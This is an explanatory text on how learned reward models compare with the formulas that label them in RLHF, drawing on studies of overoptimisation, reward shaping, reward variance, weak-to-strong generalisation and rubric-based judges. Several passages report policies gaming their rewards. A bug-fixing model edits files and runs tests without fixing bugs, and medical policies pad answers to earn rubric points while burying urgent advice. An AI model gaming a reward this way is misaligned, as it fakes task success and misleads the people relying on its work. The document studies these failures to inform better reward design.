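The most direct remedy for poor coverage is to label the policy's new behaviour and retrain r̂. Christiano and colleagues saw policies fail at the video game Pong when all the labels were collected before policy training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimisation into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same in every round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each with new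 labels for 1,000 prompts. Training on all the labels collected so far worked best, though retraining r̂ then takes more computation each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

New labels don't always fix a model that has learned the wrong features. Tien and colleagues added labels on ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds and still got poor policies despite high test accuracy.

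Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that a policy gains less from an error in any one of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a gold model. The method requires running every model on every answer. It also offers little protection against an error that all the models share. For example, if the large box was red in every comparison, they may all have learned to favour red.

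Developers can also limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. Tien and colleagues penalised behaviour that a classifier recognised as unlike the training data, but the policy exploited the classifier's errors and did even worse. A limit also lowers performance if r̂ could have guided the policy further. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the coefficient that ties the policy to its starting point from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100 Elo points.

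These remedies make most sense when labels come from people. If the designer has a formula f that runs as quickly as r̂, scoring the options with f avoids r̂'s errors altogether. If f is slow, the number of runs matters. The delivery company's simulator takes ten minutes per plan, so four rounds of 1,000 new pairs, or 8,000 plans, would take about 13 hours on 100 machines.

A faster option is to use f only on the 100 plans that r̂ ranks highest among the morning's 10,000, which takes ten minutes on the same machines. If one plan in 10,000 is faulty, the shortlist will usually contain at most one, and f will reject it. This method can't recover a good plan that r̂ ranked 5,000th. But the 100 scores from f provide 4,950 labelled pairs for retraining r̂, all from the top of its ranking.

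## Why can training on the learned model work better than training on the formula itself?

A policy trained on r̂ sometimes scores higher under f than a policy trained on f itself. This can happen because a formula can rank every option correctly and still give a policy little to learn from early in training, and r̂ can differ from f in ways that happen to help. The improvement doesn't come from extra information, since r̂ learned only from labels that f produced.

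### Robots and video games in 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks whose true rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities. For each task, they trained on the true reward and on networks fitted to 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and averaged five runs. With 700 labels, the results nearly matched those of the true reward on every task, although training was less stable. With 1,400 labels, the results were slightly better than those of the true reward. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that the learned reward was perhaps "slightly better shaped" because it gives positive scores to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

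The advantage was small, and it may have other causes. The researchers rescaled the learned rewards to a constant spread and gave policies trained on them a bonus for varying their actions. If the policies trained on the true reward weren't treated the same way, that could explain a small advantage.

Results on seven Atari games were mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, policies trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, policies trained on synthetic labels eventually came close but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up. When all the labels came from the start of training, policies for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same movements in endless rallies. The early clips showed an untrained player, so the learned reward r̂ captured only part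 of the true reward.

In two other cases the learned reward had a clearer advantage, but the labels came from people. For Ant, a four-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. Their labels produced much better results than synthetic ones, although the formula also contained a less useful bonus for staying upright. In Enduro, a racing game, a player that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the algorithm learned little from the true score or from synthetic labels. People tended to favour any progress toward passing, and the same algorithm found a better policy with their labels than with the true score. Each human result came from a single run. More importantly, these gains came from guidance that the formulas lacked or contained in a less useful form, so they don't show that labels computed from f can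 have the same effect.

A later comparison favoured the true reward. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, trained simulated robots on fixed datasets, so the policies couldn't try out new behaviour. The labels compared 20-step clips and followed Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true reward. Across nine datasets, policies averaged 85 with the true reward and 56 with a learned reward model. Policies trained with the learned model scored higher on only one dataset, by less than half a point. A cruder method, which gave every step in a winning clip +1 and every step in a losing clip −1 without fitting a model, averaged 65. Better shaping mainly helps a policy discover good behaviour by trial and error, which may be why the learned model had no advantage here.

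### Credit before the goal

Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress, so that a policy learns faster when the main reward is rare. Suppose a vehicle starts five blocks from an address, and f gives it 10 points for the delivery and nothing before that. A vehicle that drives at random will seldom arrive, so nearly all its early attempts score zero and provide no signal for training. Adding a point for each block the vehicle moves closer would help. But if it loses no points for moving away, it can earn unlimited points by driving back and forth between two corners.

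*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes the standard way to avoid this, which is potential shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be minus the number of blocks left. Without discounting (γ = 1), the vehicle gains a point for each block closer and loses one for each block further away, so driving in a loop earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, a vehicle that waits five blocks away earns 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 points per step, which looks like a loophole. But if it waits forever, those points add up to 5 after discounting, and so do the extra rewards for driving straight to the address. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general theorem, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Extra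 rewards of this form leave the best policies unchanged, because from a given starting point every policy collects the same total from them.

The ideal potential is the highest total reward the vehicle can still expect from each state. With this potential, the shaped rewards are the advantages that sped up learning in the grid worlds of Knox and colleagues, and a mistake lowers the reward immediately.

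Labels based on total reward can also produce early credit, though less reliably. A label shows which clip earned more in total, but not which step earned it. Suppose the vehicle drives the last three blocks and delivers in one clip, and stays parked in another. f gives all the points to the final step, but a network that spreads them over the whole approach fits the label just as well, and a policy trained on that network gets credit before it has ever made a delivery. However, this spread may not have the form of F, so it can change which policy is best.

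A designer could instead shape f by hand, which requires no labels but requires a good idea of what progress looks like. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a language model to fix software bugs. Whole groups of attempts scored zero, so their scores gave training no direction. Adding points for actions like editing a file or running the tests solved that problem, but the model learned to take those actions instead of fixing bugs, and its rate of passing tests stayed at about 5%. Better shaping might not have helped, because the real goal was beyond this model's ability. A preference model trained on labels from the tests would have had the same difficulty, because every comparison is a tie when every attempt in a group fails every test.

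### Scores that are too close together

A reward can also be hard to learn from because it barely distinguishes between the answers that a policy gives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score of an answer − average score for that prompt)²

The averages are taken over the policy's own answers. If a policy picks delivery trips A and B equally often and f scores them 0.67 and 0.69, the variance of the scores is 0.0001. A model that scores them 0 and 1 is just as accurate, but its scores have a variance of 0.25.

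Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

if everything else stays the same. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. When the likely answers all have nearly the same score, a small change to the policy hardly affects its average score, so the gradient that guides training is close to zero. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly from there.

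A second theorem applies to a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for every answer. Training this policy on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training it on a reward that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The fast reward gives a high score to one good answer and low scores to all the others.

To test this on language models, Razin and colleagues used a published reward model as the ground truth f. They used it to label pairs of answers to about 33,000 prompts, then trained five reward models on the labels. The five differed in how many of the pairs came from the policy the model would later be used to train. They also tested a reward that shrinks the ground truth's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt. The table shows some of these rewards.

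| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |

In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned model raised the ground-truth score more than training on the ground truth did, even though the learned model ranked at least a third of the pairs incorrectly. Training on the shrunken reward raised the score much more slowly than training on less accurate models. But with longer training, the gains from a learned model levelled off sooner than the gains from the ground truth, and the ground-truth score could fall as the policy exploited the model's errors. Accurate rewards also produced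 the same gain with less drift from the starting policy.

Multiplying f by a constant raises the variance, but it may not help because it also magnifies the noise in a gradient estimated from a few sampled answers. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that such scaling didn't change the pattern.

To remove differences in overall scale, the researchers rescaled each reward to have a total variance of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The variances in the table therefore show roughly what share of the total lies between answers to the same prompt. For the ground truth, this share is about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts having higher average scores than others, which is no use to a policy because it can't choose its prompts. A preference model learns only from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't push it to reproduce the differences between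 prompts.

If this explains the advantage, a designer could get the same advantage without a preference model by subtracting each prompt's average from f and enlarging the remaining differences. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a similar adjustment, which raises the variance of the scores in a group of answers while keeping their average and order the same.

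Another test by Razin and colleagues suggests that this may not be the whole explanation. They rescaled the rewards so that each reward model had the same average variance within prompts, then measured how well the original variances correlated with the policies' gains in the ground truth. The correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.41 for the same policy before rescaling and 0.83 for a larger policy in the main experiment. Each comparison included only six reward models, so these figures are too uncertain to show how much of the advantage rescaling would remove.

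High variance also helps little if the model is too inaccurate. Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on each of four published reward models. Training on the model with the highest variance and lowest accuracy raised that model's score by 0.58 but the ground-truth score by only 0.09. Training on a more accurate model raised that model's score by 0.29 and the ground-truth score by 0.17. The best reward model varied from one policy to another. Variance matters only in gradual training. Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the model ranks responses, so no learned model can do better than f there.

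### When a wrong score helps

Sometimes a correct score slows training down because it makes a mediocre answer too attractive. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how this happens in a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable number, as in the theorem of Razin and colleagues. The higher the number, the likelier the answer. During training it changes at the rate

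probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose an excellent answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and all the others score −1. The average score is −0.44. Training raises the excellent answer's logit at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer. Once it gives almost no other answer, the scores hardly vary and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this stall can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

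Now suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average falls to −0.98, the excellent answer's number rises at a rate of about 0.020, and the mediocre answer's number falls slightly, so the policy moves straight toward the excellent answer. A learned model might make this mistake by luck, but preference training isn't designed to produce it, and a designer can make the same change to f by hand.

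Shang and colleagues tried this by training a small language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the answer met both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easy one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards usually worked well. In other cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The effect of changing f therefore depends on what the policy can already do.

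It is hard to predict which errors will help. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory, and tested it on 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted how much a policy would improve better than the original did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4.

### Judging can be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues offer another reason why reward models work well, but they compare training a policy on a reward model fitted to preference labels with fitting the policy to the labels directly. The direct method they study, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the winning answers more likely relative to the losing ones.

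They prove that under ideal conditions, training with a reward model, which can only lose information, produces the same policy as training without one. Any policy implies a reward for each answer, equal to the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. A reward r also implies a policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. This policy is the best one if training maximises the reward plus a bonus for variety. Converting a policy into its reward and back returns the original policy, since e^(log p) = p. So both methods produce the same policy if the reward models considered are exactly those that the available policies imply, and every stage of training finds its optimum. A second theorem extends this to training that penalises drift from a starting policy, provided the best policy is among those available.

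Swamy and colleagues got better results by training a reward model first than by training directly on the preference data. They trained language models to summarise text, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both routes. In the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the two-stage route's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when they reduced the amount of data. Generating summaries for nearly three times as many prompts barely improved the result, so training on additional summaries is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

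They favour the explanation that judging an output can be easier to learn than producing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to check whether a path reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every point. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer labels. Later training only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. The summarising task fits this account, because a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking summaries as one the same size as the policy.

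The account also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging an output is no easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where the two-stage route improved the win rate by only about one point. They also tried labels from ROUGE-L, a formula that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one, and the two-stage route brought no improvement. To reproduce this formula, a reward model would have to learn the human summary for every prompt, and a model that had learned those summaries could output them directly.

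None of these experiments compares training on r̂ with training on a known f. A designer who has f can already score outputs with it and doesn't need to learn a model to do so. For that designer, the results support training a policy by reinforcement learning instead of fitting it directly to labels, but they don't support replacing f with r̂.

### Substitutes for a slow or late formula

A learned model has a simpler advantage when f is too slow to use throughout training. Suppose the delivery company needs 100,000 scores to train a policy that writes route plans. At ten minutes per plan, its simulator would take about a week on 100 machines. In one day, it could provide only 14,400 scores. The model r̂, which the company fitted to comparisons between 2,000 old plans, can score all 100,000 in ten seconds. After a day, the policy trained on r̂ may well be better under f than one trained on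 the simulator, because it had more training. Zeng and colleagues built a substitute of this kind, a network that scores programs without running them.

Storing f's results wouldn't save much time, because a policy in training keeps producing new plans. But the company could fit a network to the 2,000 scores without turning them into comparisons. That network would be as fast as the preference model, and it would learn from how far apart two plans' scores are as well as from which plan scored higher.

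Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting r̂ to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards so that essentially only the sign mattered, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore be useful even when exact scores are available, though a designer might get some of the same benefit by putting the scores on a more even scale before fitting.

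A learned model can also give the policy feedback during a task when f gives only a total at the end. If r̂ scores each step and its scores add up to a total for the trip, it can be trained on comparisons between whole trips, though it may credit the wrong steps. A network fitted directly to the trips' total scores can divide them among steps in the same way, so this benefit doesn't depend on comparisons. If f is itself a sum over steps, the company can just report each part as it occurs.

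Finally, a neural network is differentiable, so a program can calculate how its score would change with a small change in each input. Suppose a plan has 20 adjustable settings, such as departure time and target speed on each street. With r̂, the company can find which way to adjust all of them in one calculation. Testing each setting separately in the simulator would take 20 extra runs, or 200 minutes on one machine. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't need the network to be differentiable, since it only uses the scores. The company can also differentiate f directly if it is a weighted sum of smooth functions. When f is a simulator, a network fitted to its scores is as differentiable as one fitted to comparisons.

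## What does the model take from sources other than the labels?

A model trained only on a formula's labels can agree with people more often than the formula does, by departing from the formula mostly where the formula disagrees with people.

The model r̂ copies label errors that it can predict from its input, while random errors average out. Suppose the delivery company's safety mark depends on a brake sensor, and faults in the sensor make f prefer the wrong trip in 20% of comparisons. The model receives only the streets and the departure time. If the faults are random, most labels for any two routes are still right, and a model that learns the majority label will be right about nearly every pair. If the sensor instead misreads every trip across a cobbled bridge, the wrong labels follow a pattern in the streets, and r̂ learns to give routes over the bridge lower scores.

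Averaging out errors doesn't break the limit from information theory, but it depends on the assumption that the same streets deserve the same score, whatever the sensor reads. The formula doesn't contain that assumption. Here the designer made it by choosing the inputs, while in other systems it comes from the network's architecture or pretraining.

### Learning to search from a word-matching formula

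An early demonstration came from search engines, where BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents. BM25 scores a document higher the more often it contains the query's words, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for the document's length. It treats "car" and "automobile" as unrelated words.

Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, used BM25 to score the top 1,000 documents for each of about six million AOL search queries, and trained neural networks on those scores. They tested the networks and BM25 against human judgements of relevance, for 250 queries on a news collection and 200 on a web collection. Their main measure was mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when relevant documents come nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The best network improved on BM25's MAP from 0.250 to 0.284 on the news collection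 and from 0.102 to 0.139 on the web collection, relative gains of over 13% and 35%.

The researchers tried three kinds of input and three training objectives. These are the MAP scores on the news collection, where BM25 got 0.250:

| Input to the network | Predict BM25's score | Predict which document wins | Predict a probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's own ingredients | 0.196 | 0.194 | 0.219 |
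| Word counts | 0.214 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| Learned word vectors | 0.242 | 0.281 | 0.284 |

Only two of the nine networks beat BM25. The networks that received BM25's inputs, such as word frequencies and document lengths, had all the information needed to reproduce its formula, but they overfitted. They had almost no error on the training queries but much more on new ones.

Word vectors are lists of numbers that a network can adjust so that related words get similar lists. This lets it match a query to a document that uses different words. The successful network learned its vectors during this training. Fixed vectors from a large collection of news articles gave a MAP of at most 0.188, so the gain came from combining BM25's labels with millions of real queries and documents in a network that could relate words to each other, not from pretraining. The network also learned to give rare words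 more weight without receiving any statistics on rarity. It may have learned this from the labels, because BM25 favours rare words too.

The training objective also mattered. A network trained to predict BM25's exact scores has to reproduce their imperfections, while one trained to compare documents has more freedom to depart from those scores. In the probabilistic version, scores of 12 and 8 became a 12/(12 + 8) = 60% chance that the first document should rank higher.

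The third factor was the amount of data, since six million queries with 1,000 documents each provide trillions of pairs. Dehghani and colleagues found that starting from pretrained word vectors helped when data was limited, but the advantage disappeared at about the point where the networks overtook BM25. The networks still depended on BM25 in the tests, where they only reordered the 2,000 documents it had ranked highest for each query.

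Haddad and Ghosh (2019), in *Learning More From Less*, noted that such methods needed up to 10¹³ training examples to outperform the original formula, and tried to use less than a tenth as many rankings. They produced the labels with a different word-matching formula. A plain network soon overfitted, so they tried two remedies. One combined the outputs of four formulas into probabilities. The other used 50 queries with human judgements to find training pairs that made the network worse, and dropped about half the data. In one harmful pair, for the query "pictures of easter mice", the document labelled as better was about the computer mouse.

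With these remedies, the networks on their own reached a MAP of 0.183 and 0.184, far below the formula's 0.268. MAP rose to 0.277 and 0.279 only when the researchers mixed the networks' scores with the formula's. Both remedies also brought in information from outside the original labels, either from other formulas or from people.

### Mistakes that a model can't fit

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain when a model will correct the formula that labelled its data. Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if they appear equally often.

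A model that receives only word counts can reproduce this rule by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible", and zero on every other word. It then fits every label but can't classify other reviews. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the output of a pretrained language model, which represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers. Among negative reviews that the rule could label, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the classifier 4%. Among positive ones, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the classifier 35%. The classifier also did much better than chance on reviews the rule couldn't label, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

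Suppose a wrongly labelled review has many close paraphrases with correct labels. A model that treats paraphrases alike can't fit the wrong label without getting the others wrong, so training pushes it toward the correct answer. For a model that always treats such neighbours alike, one of their theorems reduces to

error on the true labels ≤ disagreement with the rule + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the rule's error rate, and c measures how closely the wrongly labelled reviews are connected to correctly labelled ones. For negative reviews, c is 0.85 and the bound is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27) = 0.09, which is below the rule's error rate. For positive reviews, c is 0.50 and the bound is 0.37, which is above the rule's error rate, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

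In this example, pretraining determined which reviews counted as similar, and the rule determined which ones counted as positive. A preference model can combine a pretrained network and a formula in the same way. But if the wrongly labeled options are mostly similar to each other, treating similar options alike will spread the mistake.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Pretraining may give a model much more information about a task than the formula contains. In *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, to rank passages using only labels from the BM25 formula. It outperformed BM25 on all three datasets they tried. On one of them, BM25 had a mean average precision of 53.7 out of 100 and BERT reached 57.3, while the same model trained on human labels reached 73.6.

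Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a measure that puts such gains in proportion:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's performance when trained on correct labels. For BERT and BM25, the measure is 3.6/19.9, or about 18%. On the other two datasets, it is about 22% and 13%.

Burns and colleagues trained large language models on labels from smaller ones. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. But when the labels were comparisons of chatbot answers, a setting much closer to training a preference model, the larger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

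*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher with 70%, and proposes that the two have learned different things. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for a simplified setting, where the student learns easy features from the teacher and uses its own pretraining for hard ones that the teacher can't capture. They also prove that a student can outperform its teacher without extra knowledge. If the teacher overfitted the noise in its training data, a student with stronger regularisation, which favours simpler solutions, can correct some of the resulting errors.

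*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting numerical values has lower error than its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The assumptions matter because misleading pretraining may also cause a student to disagree with a good teacher.

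Training on more of a teacher's labels can make a strong student less accurate. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained to imitate its teacher should copy it perfectly and recover none of the gap. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the chatbot comparisons, but correct labels are needed to find that point.

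*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the same pattern in language models trained on a smaller model's predictions on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of text. The students beat their teacher only when data was limited, and matched it when data was plentiful. A larger student can represent whatever the teacher computes, and with enough examples it will learn to compute the same thing.

More data helped in the search experiments, probably because those networks averaged the vectors of all the words in a document, which makes BM25's exact word matching hard to copy. So the effect of extra labels depends on whether the model can reproduce BM25's mistakes.

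Burns and colleagues found some support for this. In initial experiments, students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate, and larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. These results are less encouraging when the teacher is a designer's formula than when it is a weak language model. A formula that leaves out noise does so for every trip, and a student can easily imitate that error by learning to ignore noise.

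To reduce copying, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) recommends removing labels in which the teacher has low confidence. A designer could similarly drop near-ties, though this won't remove labels that the formula gets wrong by a wide margin. Burns and colleagues instead added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term makes the student rely less on the labels and more on what it learned in pretraining, which helps only if the student's judgement is better than the teacher's.

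### Preferences that nobody asked for

Pretraining can also give a preference model values that its developer never chose. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. They then used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", which concern relationships.

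One study compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama language models and others on Google's Gemma. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training on roughly 77,000 comparisons. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the words, even before instruction training, so the preference data hadn't caused it.

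In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data narrowed the gap, but largely closing it took about 100,000. A striking gap remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too. In another test, models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons.

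The tests mostly used single-word answers to broad questions, so they don't show how much the difference matters in ordinary use. Neither love nor freedom is a wrong answer, but developers who choose a base model for its performance may also be choosing between such values without knowing it. The experiments used general preference datasets, not labels from a known formula. If a formula's labels don't relate to a value, adding more of them may do little to change what the model inherited from its base model.

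### Written criteria and a language model as judge

Many designers now write their objectives as a list of criteria, called a rubric, and use a language model to check each answer against it. The designer chooses the criteria and may choose their weights, but the language model interprets each criterion in a particular case, so its pretraining directly affects the labels or rewards.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions this way. Another model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer as a guide. For a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, it was essential to recommend a safe dose and important to explain why the full correction would be risky. The simplest way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum:

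reward = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weight

Each verdict is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, giving the right dose, plus one important and one optional criterion. An answer that satisfies only the essential criterion scores 1.0/2.0 = 0.5, the same as an answer that satisfies only the other two, (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.5.

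Alternatively, the designer can show the judge all the criteria and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this gave the best results overall, and that fixed weighted sums gave the designer more control but could be brittle.

In their other experiments, a policy trained on the judge's overall impression, without criteria, scored 23.9% on a set of 1,000 medical conversations. The score was 32.0% with criteria written without a reference answer, 35.9% with criteria based on a reference answer, and 34.8% with criteria written by people. Much of the benefit therefore came from the medical knowledge in the criteria.

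The weights seemed to matter less. In a separate comparison, the full rubrics gave 37.2%, removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Criteria also improved the judge's agreement with human preferences at every model size, most of all for small models. However, in the main experiments the same language model gave the training rewards and graded the final answers, so a policy could raise its score by learning which answers that model rates highly.

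Developers can also use rubric scores to label comparisons and train an ordinary preference model on those labels. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with 100 safety rules and used only five for each pair of answers, favouring relevant rules on which the two answers differed most. Their reward model had the highest safety score on a public leaderboard in January 2025. They also give a proof that choosing the rules with the largest differences makes the labels as informative as possible about people's true preferences. This can only hold if a rule's verdict is more reliable when the difference is larger, but a judge can score two answers very differently and still favour the wrong one.

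Changing the rules from pair to pair can also produce labels that are inconsistent with any single score. For example, three delivery trips might have marks for safety, speed and energy saving of (0, 1, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0), with each pair decided by the mark that differs most. The first trip beats the second on speed, the second beats the third on energy saving, and the third beats the first on safety. A preference model trained on these labels has to settle the cycle in a way the designer didn't specify.

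### Equal weights with unequal effects

A judge can change the weights a designer gives to different criteria without anyone noticing. Many systems score an answer by the judge's confidence that it meets a criterion, rather than by a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. The criterion's actual influence is its stated weight times its gain. If a judge gives clear-cut scores for spelling but middling scores for honesty, spelling counts for more, even when the designer gave both the same weight.

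Suppose three criteria have equal weights and gains of 30, 6 and 6. Leaving out noise, an answer that meets only the last two criteria gets (6 + 6)/3 = 4 points and one that meets only the first gets 30/3 = 10, so the answer that meets fewer criteria wins.

Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

difference = base signal + effect of unequal gains + remaining noise

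The base signal is the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain, which is 14 here. The first answer meets one more criterion, so its base signal is 14/3, or about +4.7. The unequal gains contribute −10.7, for a total of −6. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter judge, the reward ranked the answer that met more criteria higher in 99.0% of pairs when the unequal gains favoured that answer, but in only 86.4% when they favoured the other one.

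When the researchers rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, with the correct verdicts available, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that a small gain often means the judge can hardly tell whether an answer meets the criterion, so enlarging its scores also enlarges the noise. Limiting how much any single criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers worked better.

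### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. They measured coverage, the share of available points the answers earned on detailed criteria like those used in training. They also measured appropriateness, or whether the answers made the right decision for the patient, using separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training.

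| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. In one case, the advice to call an ambulance came more than 2,000 characters into the answer. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to measure how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. A policy could therefore offset a missing decision with many easy additions.

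Grouping the criteria reduced this problem, because a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the dose example, an answer that gets everything else right would earn nothing from that group. Asking for one overall score helped about as much. But both versions scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because they still rewarded long answers. The untrained model gave short, cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria.

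The results also depended on the criteria. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine but by only 11.2 in science, where the criteria often required a derivation and answers earned little for naming a topic. In writing, it rose by 16.0. Regrouping the science criteria recovered little of the loss, but rewriting them as broader requirements worked better. Mahmoud and colleagues reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to criteria that omitted important kinds of failure.

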